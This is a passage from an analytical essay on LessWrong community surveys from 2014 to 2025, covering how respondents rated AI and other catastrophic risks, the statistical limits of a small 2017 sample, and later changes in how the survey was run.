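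ingres reported this as a rise of one percentage point since 2014, but the rise comes from a change in the arithmetic. Alexander had worked out his percentages from all 1,503 respondents, including those who skipped the question, and ingres used only the people who answered it. If we count only those who picked one of the eight named disasters, unfriendly AI got 17.6% in both years. Nuclear war did gain ground, from 17.2% to 21.1% on the same basis. ingres wondered whether the cause was world events or the new respondents from the diaspora, and the data can't settle it.

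Other questions give some idea of how seriously people took the subject. In 2014 Alexander asked respondents to rate the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 1 to 5, much as ingres seems to have done in questions 71 and 72 of the 2017 form. The institute's mission averaged 3.9 and its effectiveness 3.2, which suggests that a fair number of people liked the cause better than the organisation. In 2016 about 100 respondents said they had given the institute a total of $142,000 in the past year, and about 250 reported giving a total of $484,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation.

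The 2016 respondents expected automation to make it hard for most people in their country to find work well before any Singularity, with a median date of 2050. Even so, 81% thought the "end of work" would be a good thing. ingres also had them pick two worries about a world in which machines do nearly all the jobs. Roughly 84% picked the rich keeping everything for themselves, and 33% picked the machines no longer needing us.

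The results for 2022, 2023 and 2024 don't include the catastrophe question. On the companion question, the mean probability of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe fell from 76.3% in 2016 to 59.2% in 2022. Most of the change was among pessimists. The most pessimistic quarter of respondents put the probability at 55% or less in 2014 and 30% or less in 2022, while the median fell only from 80% to 70%.

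Screwtape pointed out that the figure should rise slowly if nothing else changes, because each year leaves less time for a disaster before 2100. Earlier predicted dates for the Singularity are an obvious possible explanation for the fall, but a pandemic and a major European war had also happened since 2016. Without the question about which disaster people had in mind, there is no way to tell how much of the new pessimism was about AI.

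The wording was also a problem. The heading mentioned catastrophic risk, but the question asked for the chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe, so careless readers might give the opposite of what they meant. One respondent asked for a version without the double negative. The 2024 results label the item "fixed" and give a mean of 38.7%, almost certainly the chance that a catastrophe will happen. Subtracting that from 100% gives the 61.3% in the table, which is close enough to the means from the two previous years to suggest that the old wording hadn't misled many people.

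The question's scale seems to have misled the people who analyzed the 2014 data. *2014 Survey Results* calls it weird that belief in catastrophic risk was associated with less agreement with ideas popular on LessWrong, including the institute's mission (a correlation of −0.17). But a high number on this question meant confidence that humanity would survive, so the people who believed in the mission were, unsurprisingly, somewhat more worried than everyone else.

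### Slate Star Codex readers in early 2017

The nearest evidence from 2017 comes from readers of Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. In January, eight months before ingres's survey opened, he asked them how concerned they were about bioterrorism, and then about superintelligent AI, as threats to humanity. He published the answers on the blog as charts but did not discuss the one about AI. The first reader to comment was surprised by "the middling results on AI risk".

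Alexander also released the answers of the 5,048 people who had agreed to share them. Since he had asked which communities they belonged to, someone with the file should be able to analyze the readers closest to LessWrong separately. That would be the best available substitute for the missing 2017 figures on AI risk, but not a very close one. A person can be very concerned about AI and still think a pandemic is more likely, so ratings of concern can't be used to work out how many people would name AI as the most likely catastrophe. The blog's readers also differed from LessWrong's. When Alexander asked in 2022 whether they identified as LessWrongers or rationalists, 14% said yes, 42% said "sorta" and 44% said no.

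### How much could 300 answers have shown?

Suppose ingres had published the results, all 300 people had answered the catastrophe question, and 17.2% of them (about 52 people) had chosen unfriendly AI. If they were a random sample of LessWrong's readers, the standard error of that percentage would be

√(0.172 × 0.828 / 300) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, 4.3 points. The share among all readers would then probably lie somewhere between 12.9% and 21.5%.

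A comparison with 2016 has to allow for chance in both surveys. The 2016 figure has a standard error of only about 0.95 points because many more people answered that year. The combined standard error is √(2.2² + 0.95²) ≈ 2.4 points, and 1.96 times that is about 4.7 points. To stand out from chance, the share choosing AI in 2017 would have had to fall below about 12.5% or rise above about 21.9%, a difference of 14 people in either direction. A shift of about four points, like the one towards nuclear war between 2014 and 2016, would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

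Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that every reader had the same chance of ending up in the survey, which was never true. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander could show that 519 of his 1,090 respondents posted on the site, but the rest had no karma or skipped the question. A year later he noticed that some friends who had built their lives around the community had never taken the survey. One hadn't seen it because she spent her time in a chatroom.

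In a hypothetical example, 25% of people active on LessWrong think AI is the most likely catastrophe, compared with 15% of people in the diaspora. Fewer than a fifth of respondents in 2016 said they were active on the site, so the overall result would be about 17%. If only active users answered the next survey, the result would rise by about 8 points to 25%, well over the 4.7 points needed, even though nobody had changed their mind. Collecting 3,000 answers from active users instead of 300 would shrink the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

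The real gap between the two groups could be larger or smaller than that, or reversed. But opinions about AI correlated with people's attachment to LessWrong's ideas in 2014, and the 2017 survey seems to have reached few people beyond the site's regulars.

The same caution applies to the surveys after the gap. In 2014, 2.8% of respondents worked in or studied AI, compared with 18% in 2022 and between 15% and 16% in the next two surveys. More than half of the 2023 respondents had found the community within the previous five years, so they would have missed the 2017 survey. Respondents had also read more of the Sequences than those in 2014, which Screwtape attributed partly to the survey reaching fewer and keener people.

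In 2016, far more respondents wanted a successor to LessWrong with less about AI than one with more. By 2023, AI was so prominent on the site that the survey included a question on whether this focus had been good for the world. The average answer was 6.7 out of 10, and respondents regularly named AI among both the best and the worst things about LessWrong.

The increase in respondents working in AI cannot by itself explain the earlier dates for the Singularity. Their share rose by about 15 percentage points, while the share of answers at 2060 or earlier rose by about 50. Other kinds of self-selection are harder to rule out, but the median stayed between 2040 and 2043 in three surveys that ranged from 186 to 558 people and had very different amounts of publicity. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also brought their forecasts forward, though by less. It is reasonable to believe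 that opinion on LessWrong moved a long way, though the shift can't be measured exactly.

### The surveys since 2020

Screwtape took over the survey after a 2020 attempt to revive it failed. Several of his methods deal with the problems of the 2017 survey, though he never describes them as a response to it.

He uses Google Forms, as Alexander did, so there is no server to maintain. He took longer to work out how to publicize the survey. In 2022 he deliberately kept it off other sites because he wanted respondents who would find it on LessWrong, and he got 186 responses. He blamed the low turnout mainly on the loss of the annual habit, and then on his own obscurity. Based on karma, he estimated that Elo was about an eighth as well known as Alexander, and that he was about a fortieth as well known.

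The following year he asked people with an audience to mention the survey, each at a different time, and watched how responses changed. Two podcasts produced a visible jump, as did a banner on LessWrong's front page, while the other announcements made no difference he could detect. Responses tripled to 558. In 2024 he had a busy December and promoted the survey less, and responses fell by half, to 279. These swings strengthen the case that a lack of publicity caused much of the low turnout in 2017.

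Length has been harder to control. Respondents in 2023 thought the survey was too long, so Screwtape cut it by about a third for 2024, to roughly 100 questions. An experienced survey-maker advised him to stop at 70 for 2025, but he admitted that he had failed to. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) tells people that the quickest and most general questions mostly come first, and that they can answer for five minutes, leave the rest blank and submit. Screwtape had posted a draft in *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025) a month before opening the survey, and set aside November for suggestions. In 2017, gjm's long list of objections arrived when people were already filling in the form.

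In 2024 the survey asked how often people used chatbots and similar language models, and 59% said at least daily. The shortened 2025 form had nothing on the subject, which makes it less useful for following opinion about AI. When a reader asked about the omission, Screwtape replied that those questions "fell victim to the culling". The 2025 survey was due to close on 8 January 2026, with an analysis to follow later that month, but no published results have turned up.
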